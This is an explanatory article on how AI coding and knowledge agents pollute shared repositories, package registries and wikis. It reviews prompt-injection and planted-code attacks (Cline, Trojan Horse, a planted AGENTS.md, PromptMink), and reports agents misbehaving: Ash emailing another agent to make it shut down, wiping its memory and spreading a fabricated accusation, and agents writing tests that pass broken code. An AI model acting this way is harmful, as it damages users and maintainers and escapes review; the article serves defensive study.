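# How AI agents contaminate shared code repositories, package registries and encyclopaedias

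## What does it mean for an AI agent to contaminate a shared resource?

An AI agent contaminates a shared resource when it writes false or harmful content that stays in a place where many parties read and rely on it. The place may be a code repository, a public store of software packages, an encyclopaedia such as Wikipedia or a company's internal knowledge base. The content may be a bug, a backdoor (a hidden feature that gives an attacker access under conditions the attacker knows) or a falsified citation, whose source does not exist or does not support the statement. People put all of these into shared resources long before language models existed, but language models now write some of the content, and other language models are among its readers.

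*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, defines an AI agent by a loop: the language model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. Software around the model turns its text into actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and feeds the results back in. That software may or may not pause for a person's approval at certain steps. An agent with a GitHub account or a wiki login can publish. Agents already produce some of the resources that other agents use. The report cites work from the UK's AI Security Institute on tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside software and data. Signs of AI authorship in those tools rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

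### How a change gets in, and how it gets out again

A code repository holds a project's files and their history. To change something, a contributor makes a separate copy of the project (a fork) or opens a separate line of work inside it (a branch), and saves the edits there as commits, each a recorded set of changes. The contributor then opens a pull request to propose those commits for the main version. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists a discussion, a view of exactly which lines changed, and the results of automated tests as parts of a pull request. Maintainers, who have authority to accept changes, review the proposal and merge or reject it.

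Projects differ in how closely they follow this process. According to GitHub's *Incorporating changes from a pull request*, anyone with push access (permission to write to the repository) can complete a merge, and a project can let merges go through automatically once its requirements are met. Depending on the settings, an agent with push access may therefore be able to merge a change that no one else has reviewed. A bad commit is fairly easy to undo because the repository keeps the earlier versions. But Git, the most widely used version control system, also puts a full copy of the repository on every developer's machine, and a fix to the shared repository doesn't reach those copies until their owners update them.

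Most users get the code from a package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, rather than from the repository. From time to time, the maintainers bundle the code into a numbered release and upload it to the registry. When a user installs one package, the installer also fetches its dependencies, the components it needs to run, and then the dependencies of those. Usually nobody at the registry reads a release before it is published, and installing a package can run code from it.

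Wikis publish changes even faster. Anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, and an edit goes live as soon as it is saved. Other editors may check it afterwards. The site keeps every version of a page, so an editor can undo, or revert, a change in a few clicks. The revert adds a new version and leaves the bad one in the page history.

An agent that later takes in any of this content is a downstream agent. It can do so by installing a package or through retrieval, in which the system fetches documents while it is answering and adds their text to the model's input. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes how retrieval works in systems that write code. A user sends a request, q. A retriever searches a knowledge base for the most relevant entries, a re-ranker narrows them to a handful, E, and the model produces the output y = LLM(q, E). Anyone who can change E can therefore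 change y without access to the model. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of gets, an old C function that reads typed input and that attackers can exploit. If the retrieved code uses gets, the newly written code may well use it too.

Training is slower and harder to reverse. A model's developer gathers a huge body of text, including Wikipedia and GitHub, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts that text well. The trained model has no link back to its sources, so if an editor later corrects an article, the correction doesn't reach a model that has already learned from the old version.

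### The definition, and what stands behind it

*A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of harm "digital environment contamination". It defines the term as long-term damage that a compromised agent does to the digital world outside it, affecting other agents indirectly by "polluting the shared information ecosystem they rely on". An agent is compromised when an attacker has diverted it from its operator's purpose through its inputs, memory, tools or model.

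They give two examples. A compromised coding agent contributes code with hidden logic bugs or backdoors. A corrupted knowledge-management agent, which maintains reference material, alters Wikipedia pages or internal knowledge bases by falsifying citations or inserting biased descriptions. They write that this "indirectly infects all agents dependent on the polluted information sources".

Kong and colleagues describe this risk in one paragraph of a very long survey, without an experiment to support it. They demonstrate attacks on MCP and on A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, but as examples of other risks. They classify attacks one to four under malicious tools and attack five under poisoned descriptions. The paragraph's only citation, number 173 in the survey's reference list, follows the claim that compromised agents can systematically inject subtle errors into platforms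 like GitHub and Wikipedia. It refers to the study by Lin and colleagues, which does not test that claim.

Lin and colleagues tested whether planting vulnerable code in a knowledge base leads models to write vulnerable code. They took 12,053 functions in four programming languages, each with a secure and a vulnerable version, built a knowledge base from the secure versions, and then played the attacker by adding vulnerable ones. When the attacker could foresee the user's request, one planted example was enough to make about 48% of the code from one model, CodeLlama, vulnerable. When the attacker couldn't foresee the request, adding vulnerable code equal to 20% of the knowledge base made about 36% of the generated code vulnerable. Some of these vulnerabilities may not come from the planted code, since models also write insecure code on their own. Gadey and colleagues cite a study that found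 62.07% of generated C programs vulnerable with no retrieved examples. Lin and colleagues' study supports the claim that bad code in a knowledge base makes its way into new code, but it doesn't show an agent putting bad code into a public repository. No agent in the study contributes to a public platform, and the researchers assume that an attacker can get the code there.

The word "all" may also be too strong. In the attack that Gadey and colleagues study, planted code takes effect only if the victim's system ingests the source and a later request retrieves that entry. An agent can depend on Wikipedia every day and never open the altered article. Even where Lin and colleagues' planted example had its strongest effect, about half of the generated code was not vulnerable. The sentence would hold if "dependent" meant only agents that took in the bad content and acted on it, but it would then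 be true by definition, and the number of such agents would still be unknown.

### Four conditions

Leave out "all", and the definition and its two examples imply four conditions, over and above the content being false or harmful.

An AI agent contaminates a shared resource when it writes content that remains there after its run ends and that others rely on for code they install, facts they repeat or text they train on. The resource is shared in that many parties read it and agents can write to it. Switching the agent off does not remove the content.

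Resources can be shared to different degrees. Kong and colleagues count internal knowledge bases alongside Wikipedia, which seems right, since fifty agents inside one company can depend on the same bad page just as strangers can. But including them blurs the survey's categories, because its separate entry on corrupted memory and knowledge also describes a form of contamination, in which an agent retrieves a bad item from a shared knowledge base, stores it in its own memory, and later writes it back for others to find.

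Reliance is the hardest condition for an investigator to establish, because a site's owner can usually see who wrote a page but can't as easily see who believed it. A backdoored package that nobody has installed is a hazard that hasn't hurt anyone yet. It still seems sensible to call it contamination if others could rely on it, and to treat the number who did as a separate question. That number could be large. Kong and colleagues report that MCP's own PyPI package was downloaded over 9 million times in a single month of 2025.

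### Neighbouring terms

Writers on agent security use several overlapping words for attacks that involve bad text, and contamination is easy to confuse with at least three of them.

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. It can cause contamination, as when a coding agent obeys an attacker's comment on a software project and commits a backdoor. It can also result from contamination, if an agent writes text into a shared page that the next agent to read it takes for an instruction. But much contamination contains no instruction, such as a wrong date in an encyclopaedia article.

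Data poisoning means putting harmful examples into the data on which a model is trained. Kong and colleagues also apply the term to texts planted for retrieval, while Lin and colleagues limit it to the training phase. The narrower sense is more useful because the two cases need different repairs. An operator can delete a bad entry from a knowledge base, but a model trained on bad data has already absorbed it. Training is one way contamination spreads, but data poisoning can also happen without an agent, as when a person uploads a doctored dataset.

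Infection can also pass directly from agent to agent. Kong and colleagues use the term "cross-agent contamination" (an unfortunate choice, given their other term) for cases where a compromised agent sends messages containing covert instructions and the agents that receive them start to misbehave. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish "prompt infection", which copies itself through agents' communications, from infection through shared infrastructure, which moves between agents that have no direct relationship. The distinction affects who can be warned, because an operator with decent logs can list the agents that received a message, but nobody can list everyone who will read a public page next month. In practice the two may overlap, since an agent that picks up an instruction from a shared tool can pass it on to another agent in a summary.

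### Four invented cases

Suppose a person publishes a how-to page with a hidden line telling any AI agent that reads it to send off its passwords. This is prompt injection rather than contamination by an agent, because a human wrote the page. Such attacks can work: Kong and colleagues hid a command in a bland document about MCP, loaded the document into a database, and had Claude Opus 4 search that database. The model ran the command, though the user's request had told it to perform any returned actions, which made the attack much easier. If the model had then pasted the same text into a team wiki, contamination would have begun with the paste.

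An agent might record the wrong address for a server in its private notes file. The error persists and will mislead the agent later. But nobody else reads the file, so it is not a shared resource, and the error affects only that agent's work. The error becomes contamination if the agent copies its notes into the company handbook.

The third case is harder to classify. Two agents use a neglected wiki page as a noticeboard. One writes that batch four is finished, and the other reads this and starts on batch five. An agent wrote the text, the page is public, the text persists, and the second agent relies on it, so on a loose reading all four conditions hold. But the message is true, and nobody using the wiki for its intended purpose will rely on it. The agents are misusing the site, and its editors would have good reason to object, but the content isn't false or harmful. It would become harmful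 if the messages overwrote an article or contained orders that an unrelated agent followed.

Finally, an editor asks an agent to add references to a thin article about a medieval bridge. The agent supplies an author, a title and a page number for a book that does not exist. No attacker is involved, and the agent is doing its assigned task. The content is false, and once the edit is saved, the four conditions hold.

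Kong and colleagues' definition leaves this case out because it covers only compromised agents. That is reasonable for a survey of security risks, but it doesn't serve people who use the article, since the invented book misleads the next reader just as much as a planted one would. Reid and colleagues use a broader definition, in which content that spreads through shared infrastructure may start as an attack or as an honest error, such as a hallucinated fact or a buggy tool. The definition should also cover agents that publish or rewrite things nobody asked them to touch. The cause still matters for prevention. An identity check, which Kong and colleagues suggest as a defence against compromised agents, would not stop the bridge edit, because the account and its operator are genuine.

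## How does an agent with permission to write become compromised?

A language model receives its operator's request, the files it opens and the output of its tools as one stream of text. Developers train models to put the operator's request first, but a model can still mistake a sentence in a file for an instruction. An attacker can therefore redirect an agent without stealing its account, by controlling the model itself or something the agent reads, remembers or runs. How long the effect lasts depends on which of these the attacker controls.

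### Instructions in files, issues and web pages

Prompt injection is probably the easiest way to compromise an agent, because strangers can supply much of what it reads. On GitHub, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or a request), and many projects use agents to sort new issues.

Researchers at Radware, an Israeli security company, and the Technion searched GitHub for text that agents can read but that is invisible on the page. They found 2,281 instances in issues, pull requests and comments, according to HeadTopics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*. About two thirds were development teams' notes to their own agents. Only 43 were attacks on other people's agents, most often attempts to steal credentials. The researchers tried the 43 attacks on five models. Four models followed none of them, and the fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, followed eight. Luna is a small, fast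 model, the kind projects tend to choose for sorting issues in bulk.

An injected instruction normally works only while the text is in the model's input, though it can work again on the next agent that reads the page. Its effect lasts longer if it makes the agent change its own settings, as in a case described in Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). The security company Forever found a planted AGENTS.md, a file of developers' standing instructions for coding agents, in a customer's Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without asking. When Forever's researchers tested the attack on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it changed its settings and ran what the file told it to install in more than 90% of attempts. In most tests, the installed program was a harmless stand-in. The new settings covered the whole computer,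 so every later session, in any project, would run the attacker's command.

The researchers wrote a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code. It worked about half the time and gave them the user's login token. Both figures come from a company that sells protection against such attacks. The Codex attack also works only if the user opens the agent in the Downloads folder and has worked there before. Forever's software stopped the one real attempt, and nobody knows how the file got there.

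### Code planted in a repository

An attacker can also compromise an agent without giving it instructions. A coding agent runs the project's code, for instance to test its own changes, and anything hidden in that code runs with the agent's permissions. For *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built software that plants such code automatically.

The researchers assume that the attacker controls the contents of a repository and knows what ordinary task the user will give the agent, such as fixing a bug. The attack succeeds if the hidden code does its damage during that task and the agent doesn't notice. An automated check, rather than a model's judgment, confirms the damage. The researchers started from 136 real open-source projects and tried to steal secrets, delete files, replace security settings or add a backdoor to the login code.

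Their software looks for code that the agent will run but is unlikely to inspect, and hides the attack there. It then tests the result on the target agent. If the agent catches the attack, the software uses the agent's reasoning to work out what revealed it, then writes new disguises. It gets up to twelve tries per repository, in three rounds of four. Some of the disguises used fabricated records, such as a log showing that the module had passed a security audit.

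The table gives the percentage of repositories in which at least one try succeeded.

| Agent and model | Secrets stolen | Files deleted | Settings replaced | Backdoor added | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, V4-Flash | 76 | 44 | 85 | 94 | 75 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | 85 | 65 | 97 | 73 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 41 | 44 | 74 | 100 | 65 |
| OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 | 61 | 45 | 94 | 91 | 74 |

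These rates depend heavily on whether the attacker has rehearsed against the target agent. When Yang and colleagues chose a random location and wrote a single disguise, they stole secrets from DeepSeek's agent in 2.9% of repositories and never managed to delete files. They also replayed the successful repositories on agents and models they had not tuned them for, twelve models in all. File deletion still worked 63% of the time, but the success rate for backdoors fell to 36%. Someone who plants code in a public project usually can't know which agent will open it, so the replay figures seem the better guide to that case. But an attacker can buy access to the popular agents and rehearse on each.

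Swapping the model changed the attacks' average success rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while swapping the software around it changed the rate by at most 9. Of the four default models, Claude Opus 4.8 resisted best, with attacks succeeding about 28% or 29% of the time in every setting. The rate for V4-Flash and GLM-5.2 never fell below 49%. GPT-5.6 Luna had obeyed eight of the 43 attacks from GitHub, or 19%. The two tests used different kinds of attack, but the gap between 19% there and 73% here suggests that attackers on GitHub aren't yet trying as hard as they could.

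Yang and colleagues worked on isolated copies, and the twelve models don't include the ones OpenAI and Anthropic released in September 2026. They also tried 20 of the poisoned repositories on two other commercial agents, and succeeded in 90% of cases with Workbuddy and 75% with Dumate.

Planted code stays in the repository after the session ends, until someone removes it. The new backdoor would reach other users if the agent committed it along with its own work and the project merged the result, though the study didn't test this. The attacker also has to expose the agent to the poisoned code. Publishing a hostile repository is easy, but getting code into a project that other people run takes a merge or a stolen credential.

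### Memory that an outsider can edit

Many agents save notes at the end of one session and load them in the next. To compromise an agent through its notes, an attacker must get a bad entry into them or control a document that they point to. The effect lasts until someone finds the entry. Anyone who can add to a shared knowledge base could similarly attack the agents that read it, as in the attacks Lin and colleagues tested.

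*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving a linked document. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and command-line access, and that talked to people and to each other on the chat service Discord. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to such tools. One researcher suggested to Ash, an agent the researcher did not own, that they write a "constitution" together for running the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the document was on a GitHub page that the researcher could still edit.

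The researcher then added "holidays" on which Ash had to behave in certain ways, and a list of banned members. When the researcher asked Ash to check what day it was, Ash followed the new rules. On one holiday it sent another agent a manipulative email meant to make that agent shut down. When asked to enforce the bans, it removed people from the server, including one of the researchers. Ash also sent the link to other agents and explained the document to them, though the researcher hadn't asked it to and the document contained no such instruction.

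By the standard of the previous section, this is a borderline case of contamination, because the outsider wrote the harmful rules and the agent spread them. Shapira and colleagues don't report any agent obeying the document after receiving the link. In another of their cases, an agent refused to pass on injected instructions that a researcher had hidden in encoded text, in an image and behind fake administrator tags. The agent may have refused because those attempts were openly suspicious, whereas the constitution began as a friendly joint project. The study consists of single cases, so it can show that an attack is possible but not how often it would work.

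### Tampered tools and add-ons

Here the attacker must control a tool that the operator installs, or the channel that delivers its updates. The effect lasts at least until the operator removes the tool. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* describes a case from 29 October 2026, when the marketplace of the code editor Cursor offered malicious versions of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. They may have reached up to 5,000 people. Once installed, they collected details of the developer's computer and tried to add a backdoor, which could have given the attacker access even after the developer removed the extension.

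Marketplaces try to prevent this by tying each add-on to a version that someone has reviewed, but the check can fail. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that the company AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the reviewed version of an add-on but didn't verify that the code they received matched it.

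Attackers can also take over an agent through an ordinary software package. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes an August 2025 attack in which malicious packages connected with Nx, a developer tool, started coding agents on victims' machines with the usual permission checks switched off. The attackers used those agents to look for credentials and send them out.

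### Backdoored models and hostile operators

A model can carry a backdoor from its training. A backdoored coding model might normally write sound code but insert a security hole when a request contains a phrase the attacker chose. The attacker must influence the training data or process, or persuade people to download an altered copy of the model. This is much harder than posting an issue, but the backdoor is present in every session for every operator who uses the model. Clearing the agent's memory or reinstalling its tools wouldn't remove it.

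An operator with bad intent needs only a capable model and an account that can publish. Strictly speaking, the agent is not compromised, since it is doing what its operator wants. Current models can do at least part of the work. In Yang and colleagues' study, GLM-5.2 devised the disguises and Kimi K2.6 planted the code, though the prompts for the disguises presented the work as a security test. If one account is closed, the operator can open another and continue the harm.

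An outsider can also pose as the operator. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, the agent Ash noticed when a researcher used its owner's display name in a channel they already shared, but accepted the same name in a new private channel. The researcher then got Ash to wipe its memory and instruction files and hand over administrative access. In a later test, another researcher used the same trick to get Ash to send a fabricated accusation to its whole mailing list. Ash also tried to post about it on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and failed only because its account happened to be suspended.

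### The Cline release

In the best-documented incident so far, a stranger's text reached an agent with more authority than its job required. Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install from npm or as an extension to their code editor. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up Anthropic's model Claude to answer and sort new issues on GitHub. Rizwan (2026) acknowledges in *Post-mortem*, the company's own account, that anyone could start the process by opening an issue, and that Claude could run commands on the machine that handled the issue. The issue's title went straight into Claude's prompt.

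That job couldn't change Cline's code or access the keys for publishing releases. But it shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. The nightly job had publishing keys that also worked for ordinary releases. Someone who took over the first job could leave altered files in the cache for the nightly job to run.

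Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. By his account in *Clinejection*, he followed up three times without a useful answer and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the issue-answering agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to hold Cline credentials that still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the old tokens.

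At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool, which contained one addition, an instruction to install OpenClaw as well. Monitoring by the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared, and Cline published a clean version about eight hours after the compromised one. Likhith (2026), writing for StepSecurity, puts downloads of the compromised version at about 4,000.

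How the token was stolen is less certain. Khan demonstrated the prompt injection only on his own copy of the repository, where Claude ran his planted command every time, and he says he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1680*). Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the injection to reach the keys, but doesn't trace the actual theft.

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) gives the most detailed reconstruction. In a public archive of GitHub activity, Bargury found an issue an unknown account had opened on Cline's repository on 28 January, twelve days before Khan went public. Its title closely resembled ones Khan had been testing on a publicly visible copy. Khan had separately noticed suspicious failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February. Bargury concludes with high confidence that the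 account's owner stole the token and later published the release, probably as a demonstration. The timing fits, but he couldn't recover the script the attack ran, so part of the sequence is inferred. If he is right, the theft came before the public disclosure and only the release came after it. The Hacker News reported that the culprit's identity and aims were still unclear.

Even by Bargury's account, Claude only ran a stranger's command, and a person with a stolen token did the rest, including the publishing. The agent's own permissions were a poor guide to the damage it could lead to, because they didn't reflect the effect of the shared cache.

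Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, considers the impact low and writes that the attack has "more the character of a prank". OpenClaw is legitimate software, and the release installed it without starting its background service. Cline found no sign that anyone had accessed user data. Some of the 4,000 downloads may have come from automated systems, so the figure isn't a count of victims. It is also roughly the package's normal traffic, since Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the preceding month, or about 4,600 every eight hours on average.

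Bargury objects to the low rating because he considers this kind of breach as serious as any. He seems to be judging the access the attacker gained, while Plate is judging the harm that followed. Plate is right that the harm was low, but that was mainly because the attacker chose to install a harmless program. The attacker could have used the same token to publish a malicious one to the same machines.

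## How can an agent's contributions damage shared code?

The attacker in the Cline case needed a stolen token to publish. Most agents that write to shared code don't need one, because they open pull requests and maintainers accept many of them. A bad change can get in this way whether an attacker steered the agent or the agent made a mistake.

An agent can damage shared code in roughly four ways. It can write a logic error that passes the project's tests, or a weakness that someone can exploit later. It can add a harmful dependency to a project whose own code is sound. It can also refer to a package that doesn't exist, which usually just makes the installation fail until somebody registers the name. These overlap, and the error in the next example is also a security weakness.

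### One wrong word

Suppose an agent is writing the delete button for a website that stores people's documents. A user should be able to delete a document only if the user's account is active and the user owns the document. The agent writes "or" instead of "and":

`may_delete = account_is_active or user_owns_document`

| Account active? | Owns the document? | Result with "and" | Result with "or" |
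|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Allowed | Allowed |
| No | No | Refused | Refused |
| Yes | No | Refused | Allowed |
| No | Yes | Refused | Allowed |

The agent then writes two tests. In one, an active user deletes her own document. In the other, a suspended user tries to delete a stranger's document and can't. These are the first two rows of the table, where "and" and "or" give the same result, so both tests pass. A tool that measures how much of the code the tests run would report this line as fully covered, even though anyone with an active account can now delete everyone's documents. A test in which an active user tries to delete a stranger's document would fail and reveal the mistake.

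Agents do write tests like the first two. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the graders deliberately break a piece of code and check whether the agent's tests fail. One task used paperless-ngx, a program for filing documents. The graders replaced the function that handles incoming mail with one that does nothing and returns zero. GPT-5.4 had tested only messages the program had already processed. The working function also returns zero for those messages, so the test passed on the broken code.

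*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that the tests can also be wrong in the same way as the code. If an agent misunderstands what the user wants, it may write both the code and the tests to fit that misunderstanding, and they will agree even though both are wrong. An agent that thought the rule was "or" might even write a test requiring the site to let a stranger delete the document. A second agent could write the tests instead, but this helps only if it hasn't picked up the misunderstanding from the first agent's code, reasoning or tests. Even then, if both agents run on the same model, they may misread the request in the same way.

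An agent's own tests are a weak guide to whether its code works. *FeatureArc* (2026) has agents add features to a program in stages and grades each stage with hidden tests. Among attempts at the same stage, the code passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's last run of its own tests had succeeded, and 47.9% when it had failed. Even when the agent's tests had targeted every listed requirement, 45% of the stages failed the hidden tests. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5, so the problem isn't limited to older models. Similarly, most of the failed programs in *TDD-Agent* (2026) had passed the agent's own tests.

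*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes an agent that wrote its own version of make, a standard tool that builds programs from source code. The tool passed all of the agent's tests, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. Trying it on real software revealed missing features that required about another week of work.

People who test their own code have the same blind spot. Finding out whether agents do more damage than people requires comparing what both have contributed to real projects.

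### What happens to agents' pull requests

Much of this research uses AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 agent pull requests from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) used the subset from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) and compared five agents with people who had contributed to some of the same projects. He also checked whether the projects reverted the merged changes within 90 days.

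| Contributor | Pull requests | Merged | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 12.5% |
| People | 4,027 | 76% | 11.5% |

Projects reverted Codex's changes about half as often as people's, and reverted Devin's somewhat more often than people's. For the other three agents, the difference from people was small enough to be due to chance. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the table covers agents that their makers have since replaced. People also chose which tasks to give each agent, so Codex may have done well partly because its users gave it easy work.

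Other samples give quite different acceptance rates. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code and found that projects had merged 83.8% of them, more than half without changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) counted 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 popular Python projects. The projects had merged 77% of them overall, with rates ranging from 38% for Devin to 90% for Codex.

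Some of this variation comes from the projects rather than the agents. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers the files that set up servers and cloud services. Projects merged 78.9% of people's changes to these files, 76.3% of agents' changes when the pull request disclosed the agent, and 87.4% when it didn't. Within the same repository, however, undisclosed agents' changes were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than people's, and disclosed agents' changes were 10.4 points less likely. Undisclosed agents presumably have the highest overall rate because they do more of their work in projects that merge almost everything.

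The same study identified more than twice as many undisclosed agent pull requests as disclosed ones, which is a problem for all these comparisons. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues recognised agents by traces such as a branch name beginning with "codex/" or a line crediting Claude, and counted everything else as human unless a bot account had posted it. Their "human" baseline therefore probably includes some work by agents.

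### Defects and weaknesses

Merging shows only that a maintainer accepted the code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues measured defects by tracing later bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number from people. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

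Kraishan searched the added lines for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written directly into the code. He found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, though its typical pull request was several times longer than anyone else's. The search covered eight types of weakness in three programming languages.

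These results are evidence against the idea that agents are filling popular projects with bad code. They are weaker evidence about hidden damage, because each method finds only what someone noticed or what a text search can match. The faulty access check contains no suspicious pattern. Both studies would count it, or a well-hidden backdoor, as sound until someone discovered the problem and fixed or reverted the change. Kraishan's search for reverts also relied on commit messages, so it missed cases where a maintainer quietly rewrote the code.

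### Why review misses such changes

Agents' mistakes can be hard to catch partly because agents submit so much code. In the infrastructure study, the median pull request from a person changed 71 lines, compared with 302 for undisclosed agents and 247 for disclosed ones. A single wrong "or" is easier to overlook among 300 lines than among 70. Agents' pull requests aren't always this large (Codex's median in Kraishan's data was 63 lines, close to the human median of 52), but agents can open many more of them than a person can.

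Projects cope partly by having other agents review the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agents' and people's pull requests within the same repositories. Among pull requests with a recorded review, AI tools were the only reviewers for 58% of the agents' and 53% of the people's. People were the only reviewers for 8% of the agents' and 25% of the people's. These figures may understate how often people review changes, since a maintainer can read one without leaving a comment.

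Maintainers do not accept agents' pull requests automatically. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 pull requests from agents with 953 from people, reviewed by the same maintainers. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of people's. Of the pull requests without that approval, projects merged 12% of the agents' and 61% of people's. People had usually merged their own.

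But a low acceptance rate doesn't mean that reviewers are catching the dangerous changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an earlier study in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failed builds or tests. An agent can avoid the last of these by submitting code that passes its tests, but passing tests may mean very little. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) finds that projects merged many of the agents' security patches despite recurring flaws, including injection flaws (which let an attacker's input run as a command), while rejecting others over minor issues. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) looks at agent pull requests that closed without discussion. It finds that 98.53% left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged, and that adding or removing vulnerabilities had no effect on a pull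 request's chance of acceptance.

Tidy style probably also helps faulty code pass review, though there is less evidence for this. Reviewers often treat careless code as a warning sign, and language models produce tidy code even when the logic is wrong. In Kraishan's data, the median change from Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code included explanatory comments, while the median change from a person had none. But *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* finds that well-written commit messages, which help people get their changes accepted, made no apparent difference for agents.

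### Harmful dependencies

A pull request can also do harm by adding one line to the project's list of dependencies, even if it contains no bad code itself.

The more common problem is that agents choose an outdated version of a dependency with a known vulnerability. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) checked the versions that agents and people had added or updated against the security warnings public at the time. Agents chose a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases and people in 1.64%. A fixed version was already available for 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Moving to it would have required a major upgrade, the kind most likely to break other code, 37% of the time, compared with 13% for people's vulnerable choices. Overall, agents introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies and fixed 826, while people introduced 659 and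 fixed 1,975.

Project tests rarely catch this, because a vulnerable version usually still works. Part of the gap may reflect different tasks, because Singla and colleagues couldn't tell whether people had taken on more security updates.

It's unclear how often agents add dependencies. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found new ones in only 1.3% of 26,760 pull requests, also from AIDev, while Singla and colleagues counted about 24,000 additions in 33,596 pull requests. Either a few pull requests add hundreds of dependencies each, or the two studies count them differently.

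### PromptMink

An attacker can also write a package for agents to find. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign of this kind. Pezo's employer, the security company ReversingLabs, calls the campaign PromptMink and attributes it to Famous Chollima, a hacking group linked to North Korea. The company counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months.

The attackers used two layers of packages. The bait packages, such as @solana-launchpad/sdk, offered working functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code. But they depended on a payload package, listed among many ordinary dependencies, that stole passwords and wallet keys. When npm removed one of these payload packages in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day. They then changed the bait packages to depend on the new one, which let the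 bait packages keep whatever reputation they had built up.

On 28 February 2026, a commit added @solana-launchpad/sdk to openpaw-graveyard, an open-source program that trades cryptocurrency automatically. The commit lists Claude Opus as co-author. From then on, installing the program would also install the payload.

That credit is the main evidence for Claude's part. It is probably genuine, since the project's owner had no obvious reason to fake it. But credits can be faked, and Panther, another security company, describes a related campaign whose operators forged commit authorship to make malicious repositories look trustworthy. Even a genuine credit doesn't show whether Claude picked the package or the developer asked for it by name. Pezo cites no session record that would show which happened, so his headline goes further than his evidence. The Hacker News and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious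 npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* both repeat the claim, but they take it from ReversingLabs.

The evidence that an agent chose the bait package for itself is somewhat better, though it is still the agent's own account. In January 2026, a bot named Zora wrote on Moltbook, the social network for agents, that it had created a cryptocurrency and that @solana-launchpad/sdk had a function it needed.

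Pezo infers that the attackers were targeting agents, based on the number of packages and on their README files (the description pages), which praise each package as ideal for its task. This seems plausible but unproven, because attackers have long written flattering descriptions to fool people. ReversingLabs sells protection against malicious packages, and the report recommends its tools. But anyone can inspect the packages and the commit without relying on the company's interpretation.

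Pezo also points out that attackers can test such a lure before they use it. They can try it on the model itself, as with the planted code in Yang and colleagues' study, and revise the README until the model picks the package.

### Packages that don't exist

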